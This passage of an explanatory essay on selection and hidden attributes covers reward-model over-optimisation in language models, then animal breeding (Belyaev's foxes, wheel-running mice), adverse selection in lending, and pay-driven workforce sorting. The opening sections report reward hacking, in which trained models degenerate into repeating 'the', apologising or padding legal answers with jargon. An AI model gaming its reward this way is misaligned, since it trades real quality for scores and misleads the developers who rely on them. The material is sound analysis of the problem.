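In another experiment, they trained a language model with one billion parameters on a reward that included a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The training software adjusted the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than usual. Later the reward passed a billion and the answers became mostly "the". Capping the reward would have prevented this.

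Best-of-n can't exploit a heavy tail as easily as training can, because it never makes an answer more than n times as probable as it was originally. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones, the average reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. This bound limits the measured score, but simulations by Kwa and colleagues show that true quality can still fall back to where it started.

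### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. They also used the *Hill estimator*, which measures how far the highest scores spread out on a logarithmic scale and should stabilize if the tail is heavy.

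The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for text written by Llama looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but that case matters less in practice because few chatbots write random tokens.

Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary answers. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so Llama would almost never write it. Using it for 1% of answers would raise average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. A heavy tail would allow a much larger gain for the same divergence.

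These results suggest light-tailed error but don't prove it. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and it measured the tail of the whole reward, X, instead of the error. Gui and colleagues prove that such tests are limited in general, because the top-scoring fraction δ of answers has little effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. In their simulations with a mildly heavy-tailed error (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom), true quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to its starting level.

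In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy if many answers score close to the maximum. By this definition, they find both light and heavy tails across 500 prompts. This seems to contradict Kwa and colleagues, but a bounded reward always has a finite normalising constant, so the finding doesn't show that the theorems on heavy-tailed error apply.

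### Over-optimisation without heavy tails

If the errors of reward models were light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger selection should not reduce quality. Yet researchers had already seen it do so. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate it. Selecting answers by a small model's score first raised and then lowered the score from the large one, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n. They fitted this curve for best-of-n with

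average quality = d · (a − c · d),

where d is the square root of the divergence and a and c are constants for each reward model. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues derived the regression-to-the-mean formula in the same paper and recognised that independent normal error could not explain the decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, though they also consider it possible that these reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

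Very strict selection can lower the hidden attribute if the error depends on it. Suppose again that half of a model's answers are right (Y = 1) and half are wrong (Y = 0), with the heavy-tailed error from the table. If the error is independent of Y, half the answers with extreme scores are right, so selection doesn't raise average Y. If the wrong answers' errors are doubled, errors above any high level become 2³ = 8 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. Only one in nine answers with extreme scores is then right, so very strict selection lowers average Y from 0.5 to 0.11.

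Light tails do not prevent this. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones.

| Cutoff on X | Share of right answers above it |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.02% |

At a cutoff of 2, a right answer needs an error of 1 to pass and a wrong answer needs an error of 2, which is one standard deviation in each case. At higher cutoffs, wrong answers are more likely to pass than right ones. The errors average zero for both right and wrong answers, so the reward model is unbiased for each. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal but unequal in size, the most extreme scores come almost entirely from the level of Y with the largest errors. In one simulation where selection eventually did harm, the score still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

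But dependence isn't always harmful. If the right answers had the larger errors, extreme scores would come almost entirely from right answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also notes that an error that adds the same constant to every score doesn't change which answer wins.

### What recent tests found

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, looked for unequal errors in six reward models, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, right answers had the higher average but wrong answers had the larger variance, as in the table above. For one reward model on school mathematics, right answers averaged 4.2 with a variance of 1.9, and wrong answers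 averaged 1.1 with a variance of 5.3.

If the scores were normal, accuracy in all those cases would eventually fall to zero. But real scores are often skewed, and the scores of wrong answers frequently failed a test of normality, so variance alone only roughly predicts which answers score highest. Stronger selection can also raise average accuracy while sharply lowering it on some problems. With one of the smaller reward models, accuracy over all the problems rose from 33% at n = 32 to 37% at n = 8,192, but it fell from 16% to 4% on the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as cases of reward hacking.

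Gui and colleagues found harm to be rare when n is small. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each prompt. The answers in the top eighth by score were less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all involving programming. One reward model did best at n = 2 and had lost six percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the start, by 8 to 17 points. Simple ranking accuracy and the researchers' own measure of the top scores were about equally good at predicting which combinations would benefit from a lower n. But 32 answers per prompt are too few to reveal much about failures confined to the top 1%.

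Reinforcement learning can produce larger losses. In a test on legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that answers to 141 of 320 held-out examples went from right to wrong during training, while only four went from wrong to right. The answers also became longer and included more citations and legal jargon. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The language model kept apologising until training collapsed. Since a useless answer can contain an apology as easily as a good one, the error was systematic and training could reproduce it reliably.

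More data allow stronger selection, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues assume that the true quality of answers is normally distributed and prove that M pairwise comparisons can support a gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They conclude that the permitted divergence should grow as ln(pM). If p = 1, increasing M from a thousand to a million roughly doubles that divergence and raises the limit on the gain by less than 40%.

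## Does the shift last when the selected individuals reproduce?

If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest tenth of a flock, the chicks will usually grow up lighter than their parents, because some of the parents owed their weight to a warm corner of the barn or a good place at the feeder, which chicks don't inherit. Similarly, an unmeasured attribute that is higher among the selected parents will be higher in their offspring only to the extent that the parents pass on whatever made it correlate with weight.

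### The breeder's equation

Geneticists split a measured trait P into two parts:

P = A + E.

The *breeding value* A is the summed effect of an animal's genes, and E is everything else, mainly the environment. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so an offspring's breeding value is on average midway between those of its parents. Offspring do not inherit their parents' E.

Nobody can see a breeding value, so it is a hidden attribute, and the straight-line rule predicts how far selection will move it. If A and E are independent, the covariance of A and P is just the variance of A, and the slope of A on P is the heritability:

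h² = Var(A) / Var(P).

Let S be the difference between the selected parents' average and the whole population's, and let R be the difference between their offspring's average and that same starting point. Then

R = h² S.

This is the *breeder's equation*. If the parents are 350 g heavier than the flock and weight has a heritability of 0.36, the offspring will be about 126 g heavier than the flock was, provided they are raised in the same conditions. Heritability depends on those conditions. If the farmer gave every bird identical feed and housing, Var(E) would shrink and h² would rise, even though no genes had changed.

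### When parents and offspring move in opposite directions

The same reasoning gives the change in a second trait, Y, that the farmer ignores. Selection on X shifts the breeding value for Y by their covariance, divided by the standard deviation of X and multiplied by the selection intensity. If one trait's environment is unrelated to the other's genes, that covariance comes only from the two breeding values. Writing it out gives the *correlated response*:

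CR_Y = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_PY.

Here i is the selection intensity, averaged over fathers and mothers, and h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y. The *genetic correlation* r_G is the correlation between the breeding values for X and Y, and σ_PY is the standard deviation of Y as measured.

The parents' own shift in Y is i · r_P · σ_PY, where r_P is the ordinary correlation between the two measured traits. It combines the genetic correlation with r_E, the correlation between the environmental parts:

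r_P = h_X · h_Y · r_G + √(1 − h_X²) · √(1 − h_Y²) · r_E.

The two correlations can therefore have opposite signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X is a bird's weight and Y is the strength of its antibody response to a vaccine. Well-fed birds are heavier and also respond better, so r_E is 0.6. But genes for fast growth leave less energy for the immune system, so r_G is −0.4. With heritabilities of 0.36 for weight and 0.25 for the antibody response, the observed correlation is

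0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.6 = −0.12 + 0.42 = 0.30.

The farmer keeps the heaviest 10%, which gives a selection intensity of 1.76. The standard deviations are 200 g for weight and 10 units for the antibody response.

| | Average weight | Average antibody response |
|---|---|---|
| Whole flock | 2,000 g | 100 |
| Selected parents | 2,350 g | 105.2 |
| Their offspring | 2,130 g | 97.9 |

The selected parents have stronger antibody responses than the flock average, but their offspring have weaker ones. In the Price equation, the selection term is +5.2 and the transmission term is −7.3. Data on unrelated birds could not have revealed the problem, however many birds the farmer measured, because such data give only r_P. To estimate r_G, the farmer has to compare relatives, for example by checking whether the chicks of heavy fathers have weak antibody responses even when they grow up on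 different farms.

### Shared genes and neighbouring genes

Breeding values for two traits can be correlated because a single gene affects both (*pleiotropy*), or because the traits depend on separate genes that offspring tend to inherit together. This happens when the genes lie close to each other on a chromosome (*linkage*). It can also happen with genes on different chromosomes if a breeder has recently mixed two strains, such as one that is heavy and prone to disease and another that is light and resistant.

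Associations between separate genes decay because animals reshuffle their chromosomes when they make eggs and sperm. If c is the chance that this reshuffling separates two genes, then under random mating the share of the association left after t generations is

(1 − c)ᵗ.

For genes on different chromosomes, the recombination rate c is ½, so less than a thousandth of the association remains after ten generations. For genes close together on the same chromosome, with c = 0.01, the association takes 69 generations to halve. A correlation that comes from pleiotropy does not decay in this way, because the same gene affects both attributes and recombination can't separate its effects.

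The shift in Y remains after selection stops, even as the association fades. If the effects of genes add up, average Y depends only on how common each gene variant is, and reshuffling doesn't change that. The flock will keep its weaker antibody response unless natural selection or chance alters it. But if the farmer selects for weight again many generations later, a correlation that came from linkage may have disappeared, in which case Y will no longer respond.

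### The Siberian foxes

The most famous evidence that unselected traits can change over generations comes from Novosibirsk. Dmitry Belyaev, who directed the Institute of Cytology and Genetics there, noticed that many domestic mammals share features that are rare in the wild, such as white patches, floppy ears and curled tails. He suspected that people had produced all of these by choosing tame animals. He hypothesized that this happened through pleiotropy, because the genes that affect fear also affect hormones, which influence how the whole body develops.

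Belyaev began to test it in 1959 with 30 male silver foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the procedure. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenters scored the foxes for tameness at seven or eight months and selected them on that score alone. In later years, no more than 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females became parents. The staff did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any tameness would come from breeding.

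By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and the team added a new top class, the "domesticated elite". This class made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the population after 30 to 35 generations and 45,000 foxes. The team exchanged newborns between mothers and transplanted embryos, and estimated from the results that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion from 2025, cites further evidence of inheritance from hybrids between the tame line and Finnish farm foxes, which were intermediate between the two.

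The breeder's equation predicts a fast start. The culling that Trut describes has an average selection intensity of about 1.75, so a heritability of 0.35 implies a gain of 0.6 standard deviations in a single generation. But the equation predicts the later change poorly. If friendliness were normally distributed with a constant spread, the rise from 18% to 35% elite would be a shift of only about half a standard deviation in ten generations. Selection may have been milder in those years, or it may have used up some of the genetic variation. A scale with only four classes also can't distinguish among the tamest foxes.

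The unselected traits appeared later, starting with white patches in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails. Foxes with shorter legs and tails, or with jaws that did not meet properly, appeared after 15 to 20 generations. After 12 generations, levels of corticosteroids (stress hormones) had fallen to slightly more than half of those in a control group, and they had halved again by generations 28 to 30.

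Trut calls the tame foxes' new physical traits "still fairly rare" and reports that most occur in between a few foxes per 100 and a few per 10,000, though popular accounts often give the impression that most of the tame foxes came to look like dogs. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) collects the published frequencies for the tame line and an unselected line at the same institute.

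| Trait | Selected for tameness | Unselected |
|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

White spotting and curled tails differ greatly between the two lines, but floppy ears, perhaps the experiment's best-known result, hardly differ.

The institute also bred a third line for aggression towards people. It is a useful comparison because captivity and strict culling affect it as much as the tame line. If genes for tameness also cause white spotting, spotting should become more common in the tame line but not in the aggressive one. An online discussion, *The Silver Fox Domestication Experiment*, quotes a genetic study that compared tame, aggressive and ordinary farm foxes and identified 103 regions of the genome where the populations differed or where one had lost variation.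 Some of these regions probably influence behaviour, but with only one line of each kind, we can't tell how many would have diverged by chance.

### The Canadian founders

Belyaev's founding foxes came from farmed stock, not the wild. Lord and colleagues traced them to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton started a fox farm in 1887 with two breeding pairs. Foxes from the island founded the Soviet fur industry in 1928. Photographs from the 1920s show island foxes taking food from people and lying in a promoter's arms. Breeders there deliberately selected for white markings, and some of their adult foxes had floppy ears. In *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024), Rando, Alexander and colleagues, including Trut, confirmed the ancestry. They examined maternally inherited DNA from 369 foxes in ten farm populations and found only variants native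 to North America.

Lord and colleagues propose that a trait should count as a by-product of selection for tameness only if it meets three conditions. It must appear, or quickly become more common, when selection begins. It must be significantly more common in the selected population than in an unselected one. And within the selected population, tamer animals must be more likely to have it. They found no species in which the evidence met all three conditions. For the foxes, they found no data on whether tamer individuals were more likely to have spots or curled tails.

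Replies to the paper mostly accepted the Canadian history and disputed the conclusion. Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, argue that the three conditions are too strict and that domestic animals share a small core of traits, though they agree there is little evidence that pleiotropy is the cause. Evolutionary biologist Adam Wilkins told Gizmodo that Belyaev had clearly made certain gene variants more common and brought them together, and that this is what evolution consists of. Wilkins also said a "syndrome" needs only an overlapping range of traits, not an identical set in every species. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord and colleagues answered that hardly anyone has estimated how much two populations would differ after the same amount of genetic separation without domestication.

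Wilkins is right that the founders' history doesn't rule out a correlated response. Selection can only reweight variation that already exists, so we would expect white spotting to be present in the founders. The history does undermine the claim that selection for tameness created these traits from nothing. It also means some of the changes may predate 1959. For example, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that skulls differ more between wild and farmed foxes than between unselected farm foxes and tame ones. That counts against Trut's report that selection for tameness made snouts shorter and wider.

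Some of the other changes may be part of tameness rather than separate traits. Foxes raise their tails when excited, so a fox that is excited to see people will often hold its tail up. Chronic stress suppresses breeding in captivity, which could explain why calmer foxes have a longer mating season. In both cases, the change would follow from the foxes' state of mind, even if no gene affected tails or reproduction directly.

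White spotting is the hardest to explain in that way. It comes from a gene that Belyaev named *Star*. Trut reports that even one copy delays the embryo's future pigment cells by about two days on their way to the skin, so some may die before they can colour the fur. Those cells come from the *neural crest*, an embryonic tissue that also forms parts of the face and the adrenal glands. Wilkins and others therefore suggest that selection for tameness favours a weaker neural crest, which would affect pigment, face and adrenal glands together.

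The direct evidence for a link between spotting and tameness is weak. *White Spotting in the Fox* describes several inherited patterns in farmed foxes, and the foxes with white ears, which had some of the most extensive markings, appeared more nervous than the others. Lord and colleagues point out that in crosses of rats selected for tameness, descendants did not inherit white spotting and reduced fear together. If one gene or two neighbouring genes caused both traits, they should have been inherited together.

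Supporters can point to other populations. *The domestication of the larynx* cites the work on rats as a successful repeat of the fox experiment, since selection for tameness alone also changed the rats' physiology and brain chemistry. Geiger, Sánchez-Villagra and Lindholm (2018), in *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice*, followed wild mice that lived freely but often encountered people. Over a decade, white patches became more common and heads became shorter. Both findings fit Belyaev's hypothesis, but the mice were a single population and could have changed by chance.

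### Drift

Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, and some parents leave more offspring than others by luck. So the frequency of a gene changes randomly from one generation to the next, even if the gene doesn't affect survival or breeding. This random change, called *genetic drift*, is strongest in small populations for the same reason that ten coin tosses often give 70% heads and a thousand tosses almost never do.

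A shortage of either sex makes drift stronger, because half of all genes come from fathers. The *effective population size* takes this into account. With N_m breeding males and N_f breeding females, it is

N_e = 4 · N_m · N_f / (N_m + N_f).

Belyaev's 130 founders had an effective population size of about 92. Strict selection reduces it further because the best scorers are often siblings.

Trut rejected inbreeding as an explanation for the new traits. The breeders brought in foxes from other farms and kept the *inbreeding coefficient* F, the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestral copy, between 0.02 and 0.07. Some of the new traits also appear in animals with only one copy of the gene responsible, so the founders could not have carried them unseen. This is good evidence against the idea that inbreeding exposed hidden recessive genes, but it doesn't rule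 out drift, which can make any gene more common, whether or not its effects are visible.

Trut's own figures give a rough idea of how much drift to expect. If many separate lines start with a gene at frequency p, the variance of its frequency among them is

p(1 − p) · F.

If every fox with at least one copy of *Star* has white markings, then spotting in 12% and 1% of foxes corresponds to gene frequencies of about 6.2% and 0.5%, a gap of nearly 6 percentage points. If the founders had a frequency of 3%, two lines would typically drift about 6 points apart with an F of 0.07 and about 3 points apart with an F of 0.02. Drift alone could therefore have produced the observed difference, although a gap that large would be somewhat unlikely at the lower F.

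The calculation is uncertain in both directions. The breeders avoided mating close relatives, so F probably understates the drift, but a gene rarer than 3% among the founders would have drifted less. Belyaev, Ruvinsky and Trut (1981), in *Inherited activation-inactivation of the star [piebald spotting] gene in foxes*, also report that the marking arose independently in ten family groups, which is harder to attribute to one ancestor whose gene spread by chance. They took this as a sign that a dormant gene had become active. Unrecognised carriers among the Canadian stock might explain it equally well.

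### Why replicates help

For a trait that depends on many genes, drift moves a line's average Y by a random amount with variance 2F · Var(A), where Var(A) is the variance of the breeding values for Y. Suppose the poultry farmer breeds from ten males and ten females in each generation, so that N_e is 20. Over ten generations, drift would typically move the average antibody response by about 3 units either way. If the genetic correlation stayed at −0.4, the correlated response would be about −21 units, much more than drift could plausibly produce. With a genetic correlation of −0.05, it would be only −2.6 units, and the farmer could not distinguish it from drift in a single flock.

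The farmer needs several flocks under selection and several without, because sampling more birds from the same flock only adds birds that share its history of drift. A correlated response shifts Y in the same direction in all the selected flocks, whereas drift shifts it independently in each flock. Suppose there are four flocks of each kind. If selection had no effect on Y, the chance that all four selected flocks would end up above all four unselected ones is 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to choose four flocks out of eight. With one flock of each kind, as with the foxes, the chance is 1 in 2.

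Swallow, Carter and Garland (1998) used this design in *Artificial Selection for Increased Wheel-Running Behavior in House Mice*. They divided a stock of laboratory mice into eight lines of ten families each, then selected for running in four lines and kept the other four as controls. Every young mouse had a wheel for six days, and its score was the average number of turns on the last two. They chose the best runners within each family rather than overall, which kept every family in the line and so slowed drift.

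After ten generations, the selected lines ran 75% farther than the controls. The wheel counters had also recorded speed and running time in every generation, though neither was selected for. The mice ran farther mainly by running faster rather than for longer. The heritability implied by the response averaged 0.19, close to the 0.18 that the researchers had estimated beforehand from parents and offspring. But it ranged from 0.12 to 0.24 among the four lines, even though all had undergone the same selection.

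Lower body weight was a less obvious by-product of selection for running. In a follow-up after 14 generations, Swallow, Koteja and colleagues (1999) gave half of the selected mice and half of the controls a working wheel, and gave the rest a locked one. At 79 days of age, the selected mice weighed 13.6% less than the controls. Access to a working wheel reduced weight by only 4.5%, and the two effects were additive, so exercise could not account for the smaller size of the selected lines. The researchers estimated the genetic correlation between running and weight at −0.50.

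Some changes appeared in only some of the selected lines. Garland and colleagues reported in 2002 that a recessive gene that roughly halves the mass of the hind-leg muscles had become common in two of the four lines. Selection probably favoured the gene wherever it was present, but chance determined which lines still carried it. Depending on the line, someone who had bred only one might have concluded that selection for running shrinks the leg muscles or that it doesn't.

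## Is a fixed population being reweighted, or is the mix of agent types changing?

Unlike foxes in a breeding programme, people and firms can decide whether to take part based on the selection rule, and those who take part may also change their behaviour. An m(x) estimated under an old rule can therefore be wrong under a new one, even if the new rule selects only on X.

### Splitting the change by type

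A *type* is a class of agents with a common distribution of X and Y, such as careful borrowers or risky ones. If type k makes up a share s_k of the pool and has an average Y of y_k, the overall average is

E[Y] = Σ s_k · y_k.

Write s′_k and y′_k for the same quantities after the rule changes. Adding and subtracting Σ s′_k · y_k splits the change in two:

change in average Y = Σ (s′_k − s_k) · y_k + Σ s′_k · (y′_k − y_k).

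The first sum is the *composition effect*, which comes from the change in the mix of types, and the second is the *within-type effect*. Suppose a lender raises its interest rate and the default rate among its borrowers doubles.

| Type | Share before | Default rate before | Share after | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 50% | 6% |
| Risky | 20% | 30% | 50% | 34% |
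| All borrowers | 100% | 10% | 100% | 20% |

The composition effect is −0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 30 = 7.5 percentage points, and the within-type effect is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 points. So three quarters of the rise comes from the changed mix, and neither type's default rate rose by more than four points.

The algebra is the same as in the Price equation, with types in place of individuals, and the split between composition and within-type effects is ambiguous in the same way. If we weight the change in shares by the new default rates instead of the old ones, the composition effect is 8.4 points and the within-type effect is 1.6 points.

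The split also depends on how finely we divide the types. If the risky borrowers include both shopkeepers and gamblers, their default rate may have risen from 30% to 34% only because more of them are now gamblers. The within-type effect consists entirely of changes in individuals only when we treat each individual as a separate type.

### What the old pool can't show

Reweighting can't produce an attribute that is absent from the pool. If none of a firm's applicants speaks Portuguese, no way of choosing among them will yield a Portuguese speaker. The average of Y after reweighting lies between the lowest and highest values of Y already present. Entry of new types can move the average outside that range, because a firm that advertises a bonus for languages may attract people who would not otherwise have applied.

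New applicants can also reverse a relationship that held in the old pool. Suppose a call centre usually gets 50 applicants with low test scores, whose patience averages 4 on some scale, and 50 with high scores, whose patience averages 6. Hiring only high scorers raises average patience from 5 to 6. The firm then advertises higher pay for high scorers, which attracts 100 more of them, each with a patience of 2. High scorers now average 3.3 and the whole pool averages 3.5, so hiring only high scorers slightly lowers average patience. The firm's forecast of 6 is far too high, even though it correctly measured the covariance between score and patience in the old pool and none of the original applicants has changed.

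### Why safe borrowers leave

The standard theoretical example of a worsening pool comes from *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981), which examines why banks turn away people willing to pay more interest. In its basic model, all projects have the same average return and differ only in risk. A borrower whose project succeeds repays the loan and keeps the rest. If the project fails, the borrower loses at most the collateral and the lender bears the remaining loss. Riskier projects are therefore better for the borrower and worse for the lender.

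Suppose each loan is for 100, with no collateral. Safe borrowers' projects always return 120. Risky borrowers' projects return 150 80% of the time and otherwise nothing, which also averages 120. Safe borrowers will pay up to 20% interest, since above that rate their projects can't cover the debt. Risky borrowers will pay up to 50%, because they need to repay only when they have 150. If there are equal numbers of each, the lender faces this choice.

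| Interest rate | Who borrows | Default rate | Average repayment per loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both types | 10% | 99 |
| 20% | Both types | 10% | 108 |
| 21% | Risky only | 20% | 96.8 |
| 35% | Risky only | 20% | 108 |

Raising the rate from 20% to 21% doubles the default rate and turns a profit into a loss. Economists call this *adverse selection*. The interest rate in effect sets a cutoff on a measured variable, the highest rate a borrower will accept. Borrowers apply this cutoff themselves, and the lender can't tell the two types apart.

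A bank in this position may keep its rate at 20% and refuse some applicants who look exactly like those it accepts. Stiglitz and Weiss call this *credit rationing* and claim only that it can happen under plausible assumptions. In the example, a lender that could charge more than 35% would do better with risky borrowers alone than with both types at 20%.

Stiglitz and Weiss separate this sorting of borrowers from an *incentive effect*, in which a higher rate leads the same borrower to take more risk. For example, someone who borrows 100 might choose between a safe project that always returns 120 and a gamble that returns 130 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 4%, the safe project leaves the borrower 16 and the gamble leaves 15.6 on average. At 10%, the safe project leaves 10 and the gamble 12, so the borrower gambles. The chance of default rises from zero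 to 40%, although nobody has entered or left the pool. This is a within-type effect, and a lender who sees only that defaults rose with the rate can't distinguish it from adverse selection.

Theory doesn't settle the direction of the sorting either. Suppose defaulting costs a borrower the equivalent of 150, perhaps through harassment by debt collectors. In the earlier example with two types, risky borrowers would then stop applying at an interest rate of 12.5%, before the safe ones do, so a higher rate would improve the pool. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) derive the general condition for this *advantageous selection*, which is that failure must cost the borrower more than repaying the loan would.

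### Piece rates at Safelite

Employers face a similar problem. *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025), a survey of the research, finds that workers doing the same job differ substantially and persistently in productivity. A change in pay can therefore alter output by altering who stays. Safelite, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, replaced hourly wages with piece rates during 1994 and 1995. It paid installers about $20 per window on average and guaranteed them roughly $11 an hour if they earned less than that from piece rates.

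Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, predicted how switching from hourly wages to piece rates with a guaranteed wage would sort workers. Under an hourly wage, all installers have to meet the same minimum standard, and those who could do much more earn nothing extra for it, so some of them will find better jobs elsewhere. Piece rates give them a reason to stay, while the guarantee leaves the slowest acceptable workers no worse off. Both the average and the spread of ability should therefore rise. The prediction would be less certain without a binding guarantee, since piece rates might also attract people too slow to have met the old standard.

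The company's computers recorded the output of 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because the company moved workers to the new scheme gradually, most of them appear in the data under both kinds of pay. Average output rose from 2.69 windows a day to 3.23, and its standard deviation rose from 1.41 to 1.58.

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the new pay scheme with the effects of the weather, which changes how many windows break, and of other changes at the company. Lazear therefore adjusted for differences between months and years, and found that piece rates were associated with about 43% more output. When Lazear gave each worker a separate baseline, which treats every worker as a type, the figure fell to about 22%. This is how much more the same person installed after the switch. Remaining differences between the workforces would explain the gap if they raised output by 17%,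 because 1.22 × 1.17 is about 1.43. In the version published in 2000, Lazear reports a total increase of 44% and again attributes about half of it to incentives.

We can't credit all of the other half to sorting, because Safelite introduced piece rates in its low-wage areas first. If installers there were already faster or slower than elsewhere, that difference would affect the 43% but not the 22%. Departures provide more direct evidence of sorting, since slower installers had always been more likely to leave and piece rates strengthened this tendency. The evidence from recruits is weaker. Workers hired after the switch installed 3.00 windows a day, fewer than the 3.17 that earlier hires installed under the same pay. Lazear argues that the newcomers were better for their level of experience, but acknowledges that the estimated benefit of experience partly reflects the departure of slow workers.

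Sick leave gives a clearer case of a shift in an attribute the pay scheme did not measure. Paid sick time fell by almost 60%, from 0.60 to 0.25 hours per worker per month. The fall practically disappeared when Lazear compared each worker only with himself or herself, so the within-type effect was close to zero. Nearly all the change came from composition, as the company lost people who often took sick leave and hired people who took less. However, only a small part of the workforce was entitled to sick pay, so a change in who was entitled may have contributed.

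Sorting can also work against an employer. *Employee Responses to Compensation Changes* (Seegert, Sandvik and colleagues, 2020) studied a firm whose new pay rules cut the average affected worker's earnings by 7%. Departures rose significantly among the most productive employees and much less among the others. The firm lost more of the workers it most wanted to keep, as lenders lose safe borrowers in Stiglitz and Weiss's model.

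### Surprise interest rates in South Africa

In ordinary lending data, borrowers who accept a high interest rate also have to repay at that rate. If they default more often, the cause may be *hidden type* (a high rate attracts riskier borrowers) or *hidden action* (a high rate gives people less reason or ability to repay). Karlan and Zinman separated the two by giving some borrowers a different rate from the one they had accepted.

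The researchers worked with a South African company that made small loans without collateral to working people, typically about $150 for four months at 11.75% interest per month. In 2003 the company wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records, offering each a randomly chosen interest rate. About 5,000 applied and 4,348 got a loan. A computer revealed the contract rate, also chosen at random, only after the loan officer had approved the application. In 41% of cases it was lower than the rate in the letter. Nobody who had been approved declined the loan, and the hidden contract rates had no relation to who applied, so the rates seem to have surprised applicants as intended.

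Some borrowers who accepted a high rate had to pay it, while others received a low one. Both groups had responded to the same offer, so any difference in their repayment must come from the contract. Those who accepted a high rate but received a low one can also be compared with borrowers whose letter offered the low rate from the start. These two groups owe the same interest, so any difference in their repayment must come from who accepted the offer.

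A further random draw gave 47% of borrowers an incentive to repay. They could keep their contract rate, usually a discount, on new loans for a year if they stayed in good standing. The company told them this only after they completed the paperwork, so it could not have affected who applied. Defaults were 13 to 21% lower among these borrowers, depending on the measure. This is good evidence of hidden action. The contract rate itself had a weaker effect, which reached marginal significance in only one of eight analyses.

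Evidence that high offers attracted worse borrowers was weaker too. Defaults rose with the rate in the letter in all eight analyses, but the increase was never statistically significant. For instance, 12% of loans ended up with the company's debt collectors, and that share was 0.7 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point in the monthly rate offered (standard error 0.5). The data are therefore compatible with no adverse selection, and also with an increase of more than 1.5 points.

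The company already knew these clients and had chosen only those with good records, which would tend to remove the worst hidden risks before the experiment began. It also sent 3,000 letters to strangers on a purchased mailing list, but only one of them borrowed. Adverse selection could well be stronger among first-time applicants.

Even a precise estimate would not have isolated the selection of inherently risky people. Someone who accepts a high rate may be a poor risk under any terms, or may already expect to make little effort to repay. Karlan and Zinman's design measures the sum of these two kinds of selection, which could partly cancel each other. It does separate the effect of who came forward from the contract's effect on their later behaviour, which comparing borrowers at different rates could not do.

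### Health workers in Zambia

A job advertisement can change who applies even if the job stays the same. In 2010 Zambia's government was creating a new civil service post for health workers who would visit households in remote villages. Officials hoped that career prospects would attract able people but feared that they would put off those who wanted to help their neighbours. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* by randomly dividing 48 districts into two equal groups. Recruitment posters in one group emphasised service ("Want to serve your community?") and those in the other emphasised career prospects ("gain skills and boost your career").

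All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same opportunities for promotion. To check that this equalised their incentives, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to distribute among cards naming benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the others did, but this difference was gone after training. Later differences in performance should therefore reflect who had been recruited.

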